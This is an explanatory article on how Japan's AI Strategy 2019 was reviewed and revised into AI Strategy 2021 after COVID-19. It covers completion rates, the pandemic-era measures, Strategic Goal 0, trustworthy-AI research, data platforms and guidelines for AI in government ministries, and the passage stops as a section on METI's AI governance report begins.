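# Japan's AI Strategy 2021: how the 2019 strategy was revised after COVID-19

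## The 2019 strategy and how it was reviewed in 2020 and 2021

AI Strategy 2019 is a national plan for artificial intelligence that the Japanese government adopted on 11 June 2019. It has four long-term goals and more than 200 measures, each a single task with a deadline and one or more responsible ministries. The measures cover schools and universities, research, the use of AI in industry and public services, data, and ethics.

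The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議), or Promotion Council, consists of ministers under the Chief Cabinet Secretary and adopts Japan's AI strategies. The AI Strategy Execution Council, or Execution Council, reviews progress each year and completed its first review, the 2020 follow-up, on 22 June 2020. The Promotion Council adopted a revised strategy, AI Strategy 2021, on 11 June 2021.

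### Why Japan adopted a strategy

A Japanese government council drew up an AI technology strategy and an industrial roadmap in March 2017, and an action plan with dates followed in August 2018. By summer 2019, ministers thought these plans were not enough. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) states, in its official English translation, that it was "hard to argue that Japan possesses adequate competitiveness" in AI. Companies in the United States and China were competing for the lead, and Japan had fallen behind. The strategy also gives a more hopeful view, that the contest to collect and use data in the field had only just begun.

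The other reason was domestic. Japan's population is ageing and shrinking and its infrastructure is wearing out, and the ministers wanted Japan to deal with these problems before other countries had to.

The 2019 strategy envisions Society 5.0, the stage after hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. It joins digital systems closely to the physical world so that people get the goods and services they need, when they need them, whatever their age, sex, region or language. It is supposed to combine economic growth with solving social problems. By 2021 the government had a newer definition as well, which put more stress on resilience to threats and public safety.

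The strategy takes its values from the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven principles that the government adopted in March 2019. The principles are based on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion (people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being), and sustainability. Ministers committed to respecting these values in the strategy and expected private companies to follow the principles too.

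The four strategic goals are these:

1. **People.** Japan is to train a workforce that leads the world, in proportion to population, in readiness for AI, and to attract talent from abroad.
2. **Industrial competitiveness.** Japan is to be a frontrunner in applying AI to "real-world industry", such as medicine, farming, materials and logistics. Ministers left e-commerce and social networks for later study.
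3. **Technology.** Japan is to develop the technologies for a sustainable and diverse society, in which women, foreigners and elderly people can take a full part.
4. **International networks.** Japan is to lead in building networks for AI research, education and social infrastructure, with partners in South-East Asia, India, the Middle East and Africa as well as in North America and Europe.

The goals are mostly too broad to test. Ministers suggested labour productivity as a possible measure for the second goal. In 2017 an hour of work produced 47.5 dollars of output in Japan and 72.0 in the United States, adjusted for price levels. Japan would need nominal productivity growth of more than 6% a year to catch up with the United States, Germany and France in about ten years.

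The education targets for 2025 are much more exact. All high-school graduates, about a million a year, should have basic literacy in mathematics, data science and AI. All graduates of universities and technical colleges, about 500,000 a year, should reach a beginner's level, and 250,000 of them should be able to apply AI in their own field. The strategy also aims to produce 2,000 experts a year, about 100 of them top-class, and to train a million working adults a year.

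Footnotes in the Promotion Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021), the Japanese text of AI Strategy 2021, show where some of these numbers came from. The 250,000 is roughly one year's intake in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine plus about 30% of the intake in the humanities and social sciences. For the adults, planners took a quarter of a workforce of 60 million, subtracted the 5 million new graduates expected over ten years, and spread the remaining 10 million over the decade. For the experts, they used the number of large companies, about 6,000, as a guide. These calculations are a sensible way to set a scale, but they don't include a forecast of how many such people employers would hire.

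### How the review worked

The method is clearest in the annex to the first review, *「ＡＩ戦略 2019」フォローアップ 別紙*, by the Cabinet Office (内閣府), the ministry-level body that coordinates policy for the prime minister. Each measure has a row with three columns: the task as it stood in 2019, what had happened since, and the task from fiscal 2020 onwards, which began in April 2020.

Reviewers first described progress on every measure. They then marked only the measures with a deadline in the year just ended, as either "on schedule" or "partly incomplete". The completion rate is the share of these marked "on schedule". Reviewers also wrote short assessments of each field, in which they were often franker than in their marks.

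At least some of the evidence came from the ministries under review. The economy ministry (経済産業省) prepared *第7回AI戦略実行会議 御説明資料* (2021) for the Execution Council's seventh meeting in May 2021, setting passages from the strategy beside its own account of what it had done.

The 2020 and 2021 reviews ended differently. In 2020 the Execution Council approved the follow-up itself, at its sixth meeting, and the ministers' decision of 2019 stayed in force. The cover of the edition published afterwards, the Promotion Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2020), gives the date of the ministers' decision, June 2019, and under it, in brackets, the date of the Execution Council's follow-up.

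The review led ministers to make a new decision in 2021. The draft of *ＡＩ戦略 2021* sent to the Execution Council already bore the Promotion Council's name, with only the day in June left blank. The ministers then met for 20 minutes on the morning of 11 June, with five items on the agenda. According to the Promotion Council's minutes (2021), the science minister reported that 90% of measures were on schedule, and nobody objected to the text. The few ministers who mentioned AI spoke mainly about their own programmes. Their approval made the revision a government decision, but it hardly counts as a second check on the figures.

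Every measure in the revised text has one of three labels, which the 2020 edition defines. "Continued" means the task goes on as before, "updated" means reviewers changed its content, and "new" means they added the task.

The labels help trace the text from year to year, but a measure labeled "continued" may be a late one with a new deadline. One measure was to share good examples of adult education at business forums, so that employers would take course results into account. It was due in fiscal 2019, and reviewers marked it partly incomplete. It was then listed as "continued" with a deadline in fiscal 2020, and again with a deadline in fiscal 2021. A late task can therefore be counted again under a new deadline, and the next year's rate will not reflect the delay.

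The label "new" can be just as misleading. Reviewers marked the collection of good examples of active learning in high-school science and mathematics as on schedule for fiscal 2019, but almost the same task was labeled "new" in 2020 and "updated" in 2021.

### What the figures show

The figures for both years appear in slides for the ministers' meeting, the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021).

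| Field | Due in fiscal 2019: on schedule | Rate | Due in fiscal 2020: on schedule | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 of 31 | 87% | 58 of 63 | 92% |
| Research and development | 11 of 16 | 69% | 33 of 35 | 94% |
| Use of AI in industry and society | 24 of 26 | 92% | 43 of 44 | 98% |
| Data infrastructure | 8 of 9 | 89% | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Digital government and small-business support | 3 of 3 | 100% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
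| Ethics and other | 4 of 4 | 100% | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| **Total** | **77 of 89** | **87%** | **154 of 171** | **90%** |

Research was the weakest field in the first year. The Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略２０１９」フォローアップ（案）* (2020), the main text of the follow-up, hints at why. Its reviewers wanted more concrete work on intellectual property, paperwork and international standards. They also wanted more institutes to handle procedures in English, and they wanted paid internships to help keep foreign researchers in Japan. But more than 100 universities and institutes had joined a new AI research network within months of its launch in December 2019.

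A year later, research had recovered, and the weak results were in data infrastructure, ethics, and the field covering digital government and small-business support. Of the 29 measures due in these three fields, 20 (69%) were on schedule. Education, research and the use of AI had 142 measures due, of which 134 (94%) were on schedule, so the overall rate of 90% mostly reflects those fields.

The rates for the small fields are weak evidence on their own. One more late measure would have cut the rate for ethics by 14 percentage points, and the perfect scores in the first year were based on only three and four measures. The rise from 87% to 90% does not clearly show that work sped up, because the two rates cover different sets of tasks. In June 2020 the strategy had 221 measures, and the first count left out most of them because only 89 had fallen due.

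A more basic limit is that "on schedule" in many rows of the annex means that a ministry had produced a guideline, a study, a roadmap or a budget item by the deadline. The measure on teaching materials for "Information I", a high-school subject that became compulsory in 2022, is typical. The education ministry received the mark for publishing the materials and asking prefectures to hold courses with them. Another measure was to study and promote digital tools that would lighten the load on schools. Reviewers marked it on schedule too, while noting in the same row that schools were under a heavier load than ever, partly because of the pandemic.

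So the rate is a fair measure of whether ministries delivered what they had promised on time, but it gives every task the same weight and does not measure how many people a task reached. The written assessments provide some of this missing information. In 2020 the Cabinet Office judged that many of the education measures meant for all students or the whole population had been too small in scale.

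Some measures have a real outcome, but even these can be hard to interpret. In 2020 reviewers praised the fact that 35% of infrastructure managers under the transport ministry were using new inspection technology, against a target of 20% for fiscal 2020. The Promotion Council later dated that 35% to March 2019, three months before ministers adopted the strategy, so if that date is right, the strategy cannot have caused it.

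After giving the two completion rates in the introduction to AI Strategy 2021, the Promotion Council wrote that the 2019 strategy's effects could not yet be fully felt in training, industrial competitiveness, research or society at large. It acknowledged that some effects needed time to appear. In the chapter on research, it added that the United States and China still had a high share of the papers accepted at the leading AI conferences.

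Business had made a related complaint before the first review was finished. On 10 April 2020 the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), in *AI実装に向けた政策提言*, granted that the strategy had high ideals and large goals, but argued that it needed an update that would change what companies invest in and how individuals behave. The association proposed a target for the size of the AI industry, for instance 100 trillion yen. It also wanted a much larger tax credit for companies that open AI laboratories (such as 50% of research costs, compared with the normal 14%), tax relief on the pay of AI graduates at small firms, and a new law on the use of medical and other data.

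The association represents companies that would gain from such tax breaks, so its remedies warrant some caution. Its diagnosis is harder to dismiss, because ministers had designed the strategy around tasks that the state should carry out immediately, and the reviews counted how many of those were complete. The state could have completed every task without any change in private investment.

The government moved some way in this direction. The 2020 follow-up told the economy ministry to review its support for private research spending, and by June 2021 the research tax credit covered software that companies develop for their own use. Ministers also said that investment in AI start-ups was rising, but gave no figures. They did not take up the idea of a target for the industry.

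### What stayed the same and what had already changed

The ministers meant AI Strategy 2021 to keep existing work going while they prepared a new strategy. The Chief Cabinet Secretary ordered the new strategy by the end of the year, at the same meeting that approved the 2021 one. This probably explains why so much of the 2019 framework survived. The education targets are unchanged, including the numbers. The four goals also remain, and the 2021 strategy adds a fifth before them, Strategic Goal 0, on pandemics and large disasters.

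One small change to the wording of the first goal removed the phrase "in proportion to population", so Japan now aims to lead the world outright in training people for the AI era. That is a much harder standard for a country with a shrinking population, and the ministers gave no reason for it. The new wording probably had little practical effect, since the numerical targets did not change.

Other changes that might look new in the 2021 text were made in the 2020 follow-up, including an instruction to study how Japan should govern AI. Manufacturing is the clearest example. The 2019 strategy had five priority fields for the use of AI: health and care, agriculture, infrastructure and disaster prevention, transport and logistics, and smart cities. In June 2020 reviewers found that more effort was needed outside these five fields, including in manufacturing. They added grants for equipment and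 research at small manufacturers, support for firms that share data, and a project to capture the know-how of skilled workers in AI systems by fiscal 2023.

The main text of the follow-up still referred to five priority fields. A year later, the Promotion Council counted manufacturing as the sixth and said it had been added in that review. Manufacturing now had its own target, which was for value added among small manufacturers receiving support to grow by at least 3% a year on average.

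The change does not appear throughout the document. In the chapter on data, the goal for data linkage platforms, the shared infrastructure through which organisations find and exchange data, still lists the old five fields. Manufacturing appears only further down in that chapter, as one of many examples of data for common use. This may be an oversight, but as written, the goal of getting such platforms into full operation does not cover the sixth priority field.

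## What the pandemic changed: a new goal for emergencies

COVID-19 spread through Japan in the first year of AI Strategy 2019 and led to two revisions of the strategy. In June 2020, reviewers added measures against the disease but did not change the four goals. A year later, ministers added a fifth, Strategic Goal 0.

### The COVID-19 measures of 2020

In the 2020 follow-up, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to use AI, big data and connected devices as fully as possible to fight the virus and to support the new ways of living that would follow it. Many of the measures it added for this purpose were for schools.

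GIGA School is the education ministry's programme to give every pupil in primary and lower secondary school a computer or tablet. The ministry first planned to do this over four years, from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2023. According to slides by Shizuoka Prefecture (静岡県), pupils aged about 10 to 13 would get devices first and the two youngest year groups last. After schools closed because of the pandemic, the ministry widened its subsidies in April 2020 so that local authorities could buy devices for all these pupils within the fiscal year, to support study at home.

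Reviewers wrote this faster timetable into the follow-up and added internet access that would work at home. They also wanted remote teaching in fiscal 2020 at every school that asked for it, and outside technicians to set up and run the equipment. Universities were to offer remote classes too, so that an epidemic or disaster would not interrupt the training of specialists. The reviewers called the early roll-out a major achievement, but asked ministries to check how well teaching with the devices worked, so that it would not be short-lived.

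By June 2021 the supply of devices to these schools was going almost to plan, according to the Promotion Council. The harder work of finding good ways to teach with the devices, and enough teachers who could do so, remained. Ministers ordered a survey of schools' internet connections. They also ordered support for high-school pupils from poor families, whose schools were outside the original programme. They had not yet decided who would pay to replace the first devices.

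The other early success was Fugaku, a supercomputer that the research institute Riken developed with Fujitsu. The education ministry had planned to open it to researchers in fiscal 2021, according to its slides for the Execution Council. In April 2020 Riken announced that it would offer part of the machine for COVID-19 research a year early. Fujitsu (2020) wrote in its company journal that this part had about eight times the computing power of K, Fugaku's predecessor. The ministry chose the projects and Riken gave technical support. Researchers were to study the virus, look for substances that might treat the disease, and estimate how it would spread and affect society and the economy. Regular shared use began in March 2021, and the 2021 strategy kept COVID-19 research on Fugaku as a measure for another year.

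In April 2020, two months before reviewers finished the follow-up, the government had already decided to speed up the school programme and start using Fugaku early. The review added both decisions to the AI strategy but was not the reason for them.

Some of the other measures were closer to AI in the ordinary sense:

- **Health.** A research programme on AI in hospitals was to develop an AI avatar that would help with COVID-19 consultations, and a data platform for work on treatments and vaccines.
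- **Deliveries and data centres.** The economy ministry was to develop delivery robots, and software to manage data centres in different regions as one system.
- **Public works.** The transport ministry was to handle projects in three-dimensional digital form from design to maintenance, so that more of the work could take place remotely and without contact.
- **Research.** Members of the national AI research network were to publish what they were doing with AI against the virus.

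All of these were due in fiscal 2020, and only some continued. The 2021 strategy keeps the robots and the data-centre software, and includes a measure to publish data through the hospital programme's platform. It has no further measures for the avatar or for contact-free public works, and its main text gives no results for either. Ministries may have finished both, but the list of measures alone doesn't show whether they did.

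The Cabinet Office admitted that difficulties during the pandemic, including with applications for benefit payments, had also shown how weak the data links were in the systems society relies on. Ministries had met nearly all their deadlines on data that year, so the review's figures had not revealed the problem.

A year later, ministers gave a more specific cause, saying the government had not designed My Number (the national identification number) and other administrative systems well enough for people to use them easily and with confidence.

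### Strategic Goal 0

Under Strategic Goal 0, Japan is to build systems and technology that protect the lives and property of its residents as far as possible in pandemics and large disasters, and to have arrangements for running them properly over the long term.

The Promotion Council warned that COVID-19 would not be the last pandemic. It also warned of an earthquake directly under Tokyo, another along the Nankai Trough (an undersea fault zone off the Pacific coast), stronger typhoons, and floods. Ministers expected such emergencies to be frequent. The goal also covers the tense period when people can see an emergency coming.

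Ministers called the delay in digitisation in government and business both "unbelievable" (信じ難い) and "fatal" (致命的). They said that it was often unclear who owned data, that organisations still passed information on paper, and that the laws and organisation for emergencies were far from adequate. They described the data and paper problems as ones that came before any AI strategy.

If they were right, an AI strategy could do only a little about paper forms and emergency powers, which are matters for administrators and lawmakers. Ministers were counting on the new Digital Agency and the laws passed with it for much of that work. That left the AI strategy to focus on research that could help protect people and on getting the results into use quickly.

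The new goal for emergencies had no programme of its own in 2021. Ministers promised to do what they could that year, mainly with existing programmes, and to consider starting new ones from fiscal 2022. This was probably partly because the fiscal year had already begun and ministries had their budgets.

The list of measures fits this reading. It has four measures for protecting towns against natural disasters:

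- a 5G network on traffic signals, to carry data in normal times and in disasters;
- AI analysis of earthquake, volcano and weather data, to estimate how often disasters will occur;
- a system for assessing damage quickly from satellite data;
- trials of other uses of satellites in disaster response.

Three of these are labelled "updated" and the last is labelled "continued". None of the measures labelled "new" in the strategy mentions a pandemic or a natural disaster. In January 2022, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022) sorted all the strategy's targets by field, with groups for education, research, data and other fields, but none for Goal 0.

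In its first year, the goal mainly set a priority. It committed ministers to the view that AI policy should include protecting people in emergencies, but it did not specify what anyone would do differently.

### AI Strategy 2022

Ministers deferred the details to a new strategy, which they wanted by the end of 2021. AI Strategy 2021 includes drawing up that strategy among its "new" measures.

The pandemic was one reason for replacing the strategy so soon. Ministers wrote that the response to it was continuing, that daily life and work had shifted towards remote contact, and that government systems were moving to the cloud. Cabinet Office slides said, in English, that Japan had to become "Disaster-Ready" and "Pandemic-Ready".

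Other reasons for the revision had little to do with COVID-19. Competition between the United States and China over AI had intensified, and language models such as BERT and GPT had brought a research breakthrough. Some AI services had closed or changed because of ethical problems. People in Japan had also not yet felt much benefit from the 2019 strategy. In its June 2021 slides, the Cabinet Office therefore wanted the next strategy to focus on using AI in ways that would help society and the economy.

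On 14 September 2021 the Execution Council set up a study group to work on the new strategy, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and a member of the Execution Council, chaired the group. It first met on 26 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和3年度 第1回 新ＡＩ戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2021). The other four members were Kazuto Ataka, a professor at Keio University and chief strategy officer of Yahoo; the futurist Kazuhiro Obara; Shiho Moriai, the head of a national cybersecurity research institute; and Noriko Rzonca, a former executive at Sony Bank. Officials from the ministries also attended. The meetings were generally closed to the public, but the group published summaries.

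The work took longer than planned. According to the Cabinet Office's *第3回 新AI戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2021), the group was only at its third meeting on 17 December 2021. It had a draft of the full strategy at its fifth meeting, on 24 February 2022. AI Strategy 2022 followed in April, missing the 2021 target and, by a few weeks, the measure's formal deadline at the end of fiscal 2021.

Goal 0's name also changed. The Cabinet Office called it "response to the non-everyday" (非日常への対処) in October 2021 and still used that phrase in its February draft, *ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*. By April, the name had become "response to imminent crises" (差し迫った危機への対処) in the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略2022の概要* (2022).

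The text for the ministers' decision, the Promotion Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), divides the goal into three parts:

| Part | Purpose | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| National resilience | Predict and prevent disasters, respond to them and rebuild | Build digital twins for AI to use; link Japanese data platforms with foreign ones and help companies expand abroad |
| Planetary resilience | Deal with global threats such as climate change and food shortages | Apply AI to environmental and other sustainability problems |
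| Resilient and responsible AI | Protect digital systems against attack and make AI trustworthy | Work towards "responsible AI", for example AI that can explain its results; develop technology that combines AI and cybersecurity |

A digital twin is a virtual copy of something real that changes as the original does. In a disaster, the planned twin should simulate the weather, landslides, the movement of people, rescue work, damage to power and water supplies, shelters, food deliveries, and bottlenecks between national and local government. The simulations would have to work together and take in new data almost immediately, and the system's power and communications would have to survive the disaster.

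The document acknowledged that this depended on thorough digitisation first, and it repeated, almost word for word, the 2021 complaint about Japan's "unbelievable" delay in digitising.

None of the five targets has a figure or a date, whereas the education targets carried over in the same document still specify how many people Japan should train each year. The drafters also dropped the sentence about considering new programmes from fiscal 2022. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略2022（案）概要* (2022) made some progress by listing main measures beside the targets.

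The targets also fit the diagnosis poorly. None of them mentions pandemics, although a pandemic prompted the goal, and none deals with paper records or emergency law. A promise to re-examine the rules on handling data appears elsewhere in the strategy, in the part on the wider use of AI.

The drafters also broadened the goal, counting a shrinking population, weak public finances and geopolitical risk among Japan's crises. They wanted to turn crises into business opportunities and intended the goal to help make industry more competitive.

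Some of this probably reflects the interests of the study group. The text cites a 2015 article by Kitano on building cities that can withstand disasters. It also cites a book that Obara co-wrote, and recommends its idea of a "double harvest", in which a service gathers data that help create more value.

There is a reasonable case for a broad goal. AI Strategy 2021 argued that a digital twin could also support everyday administration and private services, and a system that people use every day is more likely to work in an earthquake than one kept for emergencies. Links with suppliers and markets abroad could also help companies keep operating after a disaster at home. But a goal that covers food, biodiversity, exports and cybersecurity is hard to judge, and almost any AI project could count towards it.

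There is little public evidence of what Goal 0 had achieved by 2026, partly because nobody can say whether targets like these have been met. The most concrete results of the pandemic measures are still the school devices and the research time on Fugaku, and both efforts began more than a year before the goal existed.

Political attention also shifted quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of March 2023, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team had drafted a white paper calling for a new national AI strategy, less than a year after the last one. A new AI Strategy Council, chaired by University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, first met on 11 May. Jiji Press (2023) reported that the council would consider how to promote and regulate AI in response to rapid advances such as ChatGPT.

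## Trustworthy AI and data: what was added and what was carried over

Accounts of AI Strategy 2021 commonly describe it as giving more weight to trustworthy AI and to data. Trustworthy AI roughly means AI that is safe, fair and secure enough to rely on, and whose decisions someone can explain. This claim about the strategy is easy to check because the Promotion Council labelled every measure as continued, updated or new.

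### Counting the measures

The measures in the four most relevant chapters divide as follows:

| Chapter | Continued | Updated | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Data infrastructure | 12 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| Research and development | 21 | 14 | 9 | 44 |
| Digital government | 8 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| **Total** | **45** | **25** | **13** | **83** |

The ethics and data chapters have no new measures. The total of 83 includes two research measures twice because ministers also listed them under ethics.

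Four of the 13 new measures concern trust. In research, ministers asked for work on AI that is explainable, trustworthy and easy to build, cooperation between research institutes on explainable AI, and an ethical study of how to use information from people's brains. In digital government, they promised principles and guidelines for AI in national ministries. A fifth measure, also in research, is a nationwide system to link research data from different fields and institutions. The other eight, which include automatic marking for schools, simultaneous interpretation and the analysis of suspicious financial transactions, have little to do with trust or data.

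Much of the material on trust was already a year old. In the 2020 follow-up, the Cabinet Office argued that wider use of AI depended on public acceptance, and that the problem now was how to make sure that AI met the principles Japan had agreed to. It added four measures:

- research on explainability, safety and fairness;
- a forum on the direction of research into trust in AI;
- a study of AI governance;
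- support for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that promotes responsible AI.

All four reappear in the 2021 ethics chapter. The chapter's other two measures, to establish the Social Principles in Japan and to agree on a framework for them with other countries, date from 2019.

The common description therefore fits the two years from 2019 to 2021 better than the revision of June 2021. The labels may slightly understate the change, since an "updated" measure can require more than before. But when officials had to decide in 2021 what research to pursue, they were continuing a task they already had, after having to set up the forum on trust in 2020.

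The ministries' budget requests for fiscal 2021 also suggest continuity. According to the Cabinet Office, the ministries requested about 155 billion yen for AI, of which 15 billion, or 10%, was for new programmes. These figures exclude the operating grants of national research institutes, so they probably miss much of the research on trust.

AI Strategy 2021 also gives an economic reason for addressing trustworthy AI. Its ethics chapter notes that the European Parliament adopted a text on civil liability for AI in October 2020. It calls for working with other countries on such questions, including technical standards, so that Japan's economy does not face excessive restrictions.

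### Trusted Quality AI

Trusted Quality AI is the strategy's name for research on AI that is explainable, safe and fair, protects privacy, and has assured quality. It is one of four areas of core research, alongside basic theory, computing hardware, and the components of AI systems. Like most of the ethics chapter, it predates 2021. The national AI institutes had drawn up a research timetable for it by the 2020 follow-up.

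The area has four research lines:

| Research line | Task | Responsible bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection | Establish technology that protects personal data and so helps organisations share them | Personal Information Protection Commission, education ministry |
| Safety and reliability | Develop the basic technology for both, as part of dealing with AI's ethical problems | Education ministry |
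| Explanation | Work out in theory how deep learning operates, and make the reasons for its results understandable | Education and economy ministries |
| Quality assurance | Define what an AI system is for, and develop ways to assess its quality within those limits, especially for high-risk uses | Economy ministry |

The third line addresses the difficulty of understanding deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. A deep-learning model calculates its answer from a very large number of values set during training, and a person cannot simply read the reasons for a decision from them. Researchers were to study why the method works and build tools that explain individual results well enough to help people make their own judgements.

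All four lines had the same deadline, fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, and none had a numerical target. The same table in the strategy sets much more exact goals for hardware, such as AI chips at least ten times as energy-efficient as earlier ones by fiscal 2022. Trust is harder to measure than power consumption, but without an agreed test, officials would have to decide for themselves how explainable AI had to be to meet the goal.

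Three national institutes lead Japan's public AI research:

- **Riken AIP**, the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, works mainly on theory. Ministers gave it the task of continuing to pursue Trusted Quality AI. Among its recent results they praised a method for working out causes and effects even when some of the factors are hidden.
- **AIST AIRC**, the AI centre of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, concentrates on bringing AI into industry and other practical settings. It also runs ABCI, a large computing system for AI.
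- **NICT**, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, works on translation, speech and models of the brain. Ministers wanted its simultaneous interpretation ready for the 2025 World Expo in Japan.

The three institutes already had a joint steering committee and action plans. A new measure in 2021 required the ministries to consider how the institutes should work together on explainable AI and similar subjects, and to start concrete work within the fiscal year. Working together made sense because two ministries were responsible for explainable AI and the institutes had different strengths. But the ministers did not promise extra money for joint projects. They wanted the government to find the money by assessing existing projects strictly and keeping only those that produced results.

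### The machine learning quality guideline

AIST's machine learning quality guideline of June 2020 illustrates quality assurance in practice. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software and can test the program against them, but a machine learning system learns its behaviour from training data. Its quality therefore depends on those data, and the usual methods of quality control are not enough.

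The guideline therefore starts with how people will use the system. According to the Cabinet Office, which listed the guideline among the economy ministry's, developers set the level of quality that the situation requires, and the guideline offers goals and methods for managing it. For example, a system that recommends films can make many mistakes without much harm, but one that monitors a chemical plant for faults would need a higher level of quality and more careful work on its data and testing.

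In November 2020 the fire agency and the health and economy ministries published a separate guideline on the reliability of AI in plant safety. They hoped that a clear way to manage reliability would encourage plant operators to adopt AI.

Setting quality levels according to how an AI system will be used is more practical than asking whether the system is trustworthy in general. But each level applies only to the use the developers had in mind, so if a company moves the system to a riskier task, someone has to assess it again.

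Both guidelines came out before the 2021 revision. In 2021, ministers updated a measure on international standards for AI quality, including data quality. The Cabinet Office had judged a year earlier that Japan needed to do more on such standards.

In April 2022 the Promotion Council kept Trusted Quality AI as one of the four research areas in its draft of AI Strategy 2022. Under Strategic Goal 0, it also called for more work on explainable AI and on federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without gathering it in one place. The council expected a reputation for quality and safety to help Japanese AI services at home and abroad.

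### Linking data and checking them

The data chapter also mixes old tasks with modest changes. Its main aim is to get data linkage platforms working, first within each sector and then between sectors.

Some sector platforms were already in use. WAGRI collects agricultural data and supplies them to services for farmers. The transport ministry's platform let users search and download data on about 220,000 items by March 2021, including bridges, tunnels, dams and ground surveys. Work on platforms for energy and logistics had begun in the strategy's first year.

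The government relied on a common design for smart cities to link sectors, and ministries were to consult it when they built their own platforms. A government research programme had also developed CADDE, a system for exchanging data between fields. Its developers were to keep improving it and publish the code on GitHub. The Data Society Alliance (データ社会推進協議会), an association that promotes data sharing, was to open a full service in April 2023 with technical support from the government.

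Base registries are authoritative public records that other systems can depend on, such as official registers and ledgers. If every office keeps its own version of an address or a company's details, linking their data also spreads the inconsistencies. In the 2020 follow-up, the Cabinet Office asked officials to decide which records should count as base registries and to plan the standards and systems for them. The 2021 measure was more detailed and included a searchable catalogue, standards for linking administrative data and a framework for data quality.

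Two other measures directly concern trust. One, labelled "continued" and due in fiscal 2022, was to develop technology that detects bias and errors in the data on the platforms. The other, labelled "updated" and due in fiscal 2021, was to extend the system for recording where data came from. The system would keep a history of data as they moved between sectors, to guarantee that they were original, and a history of exchanges between providers and users. Together, these histories should make it harder to impersonate a provider or alter data unnoticed.

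Neither measure is enough on its own. A full record of origin can prove that a hospital supplied a set of scans, but if most of the scans come from one age group, a model trained on them may work badly for everyone else.

### The digital reforms

The stronger push on data in 2021 came from outside the AI strategy. In December 2020, after problems with benefit applications during the pandemic, the government adopted a basic policy for digital reform and completed the first version of a data strategy.

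Parliament passed six digital reform laws in May 2021. The Promotion Council expected several changes to follow:

- a Digital Agency from September 2021;
- a shared government cloud, which local authorities would also use;
- common standards for local authorities' computer systems;
- a review of the rules on personal data.

The government completed the Comprehensive Data Strategy in June 2021, the same month as AI Strategy 2021. Ministers left much of the work on base registries to the data strategy. Under the AI strategy's measure on these registries, officials were to follow the data strategy, which still had only a provisional title when the measure was written. The data chapter has no new measures, probably in part because the government was making its main decisions on data elsewhere and a second list of tasks would have added little.

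The data strategy also used technical work on data that the AI strategy covered. Its first version drew on the smart-city design and on DATA-EX, a tool for linking data across sectors. Both came from the government research programme that produced CADDE. The legal powers and the new organisation, however, came from the digital reforms.

### Guidelines for AI in the ministries

The 2021 revision's most specific commitment on trust was a new promise of guidelines for AI in national ministries. Ministers admitted that the national government had not made much progress in using AI and wanted it to be more active. They wrote that transparency, fairness and explainability were especially important when the state used AI. The Cabinet Office was to set out basic principles, guidelines and other measures by the end of fiscal 2021 (March 2022).

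A separate new measure in the education chapter called for trial AI training for national officials that year. Ministers would then consider extending the training to all staff within three years.

The guidelines did not appear by their deadline. Ministers adopted AI Strategy 2022 on 22 April 2022, according to the Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The draft prepared for that decision repeated the promise of guidelines in almost the same words but without a date. The Promotion Council added that many government bodies, especially the central ministries, had still not introduced AI.

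The Cabinet Office reported in December 2022 that it had first used a questionnaire and interviews to find out what was preventing ministries from using AI. It had then collected about 200 examples of general-purpose AI in public bodies and interviewed four ministries that already used such products. It planned to work with the Digital Agency to give other ministries information, including what to specify when they bought AI.

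The Cabinet Office's casebook includes a chatbot at the Financial Services Agency. Advisers answered the telephone only from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so the agency wanted a way to answer routine questions at other times. Staff prepared 78 questions and answers, tested the chatbot for three weeks in March 2021 and put it into regular use in September 2022. When the chatbot cannot answer a question, it gives the number of the telephone service, and the system records the question.

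This advice is useful to an official who wants to buy a chatbot, but less useful for a system that affects whether someone receives a permit, where fairness and explanation matter much more.

In response to ChatGPT, ministries agreed on shared rules for using generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. A government document of June 2023, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A*, explained to officials when and how to report such uses to the government's AI Strategy Team.

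On 27 May 2025, the board of the Digital Society Promotion Council, a government body, adopted a binding guideline on buying and using generative AI. According to the Digital Agency, each ministry must have a chief AI officer, who oversees its use of generative AI, manages the risks and sets rules for staff. Officials have checklists for procurement and contracts, and an expert board advises ministries on uses that may carry a higher risk. Those who run or use a system must report problems to the chief AI officer.

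The guideline is much more concrete than the 2021 promise, but narrower. It covers only systems that include text-generating AI, so it would not cover a model that scores applications without generating text. It also excludes systems that handle state secrets or other sensitive security information. However, the general AI guidelines for business from MIC and the economy ministry also apply to public bodies.

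MIC has been working on rules closer to the original promise. In February 2026 its officials sorted the legal questions about AI in government into three groups: applications for permits, decisions that go against a person's interests, and general administrative work such as giving advice and collecting information. The planned guideline would apply the laws on administrative procedure, appeals and access to information to the use of AI. It is meant to keep government fair, make it more transparent and protect people's rights.

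On 14 May 2026, more than four years after the first deadline, MIC was still discussing the direction of this guideline with its study group, and the guideline had only a provisional name.

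## METI's 2021 report on AI governance and what followed from it

In the 2020 follow-up, the Cabinet Office told ministries to study how Japan should govern AI. They were to consider regulation, standards, guidelines and audits, and find an approach that would make Japanese industry more competitive and the public more willing to accept AI. The government's science and technology council, the communications ministry (MIC), the education ministry and the economy ministry (METI) were responsible for the work, which was due in fiscal 2020.

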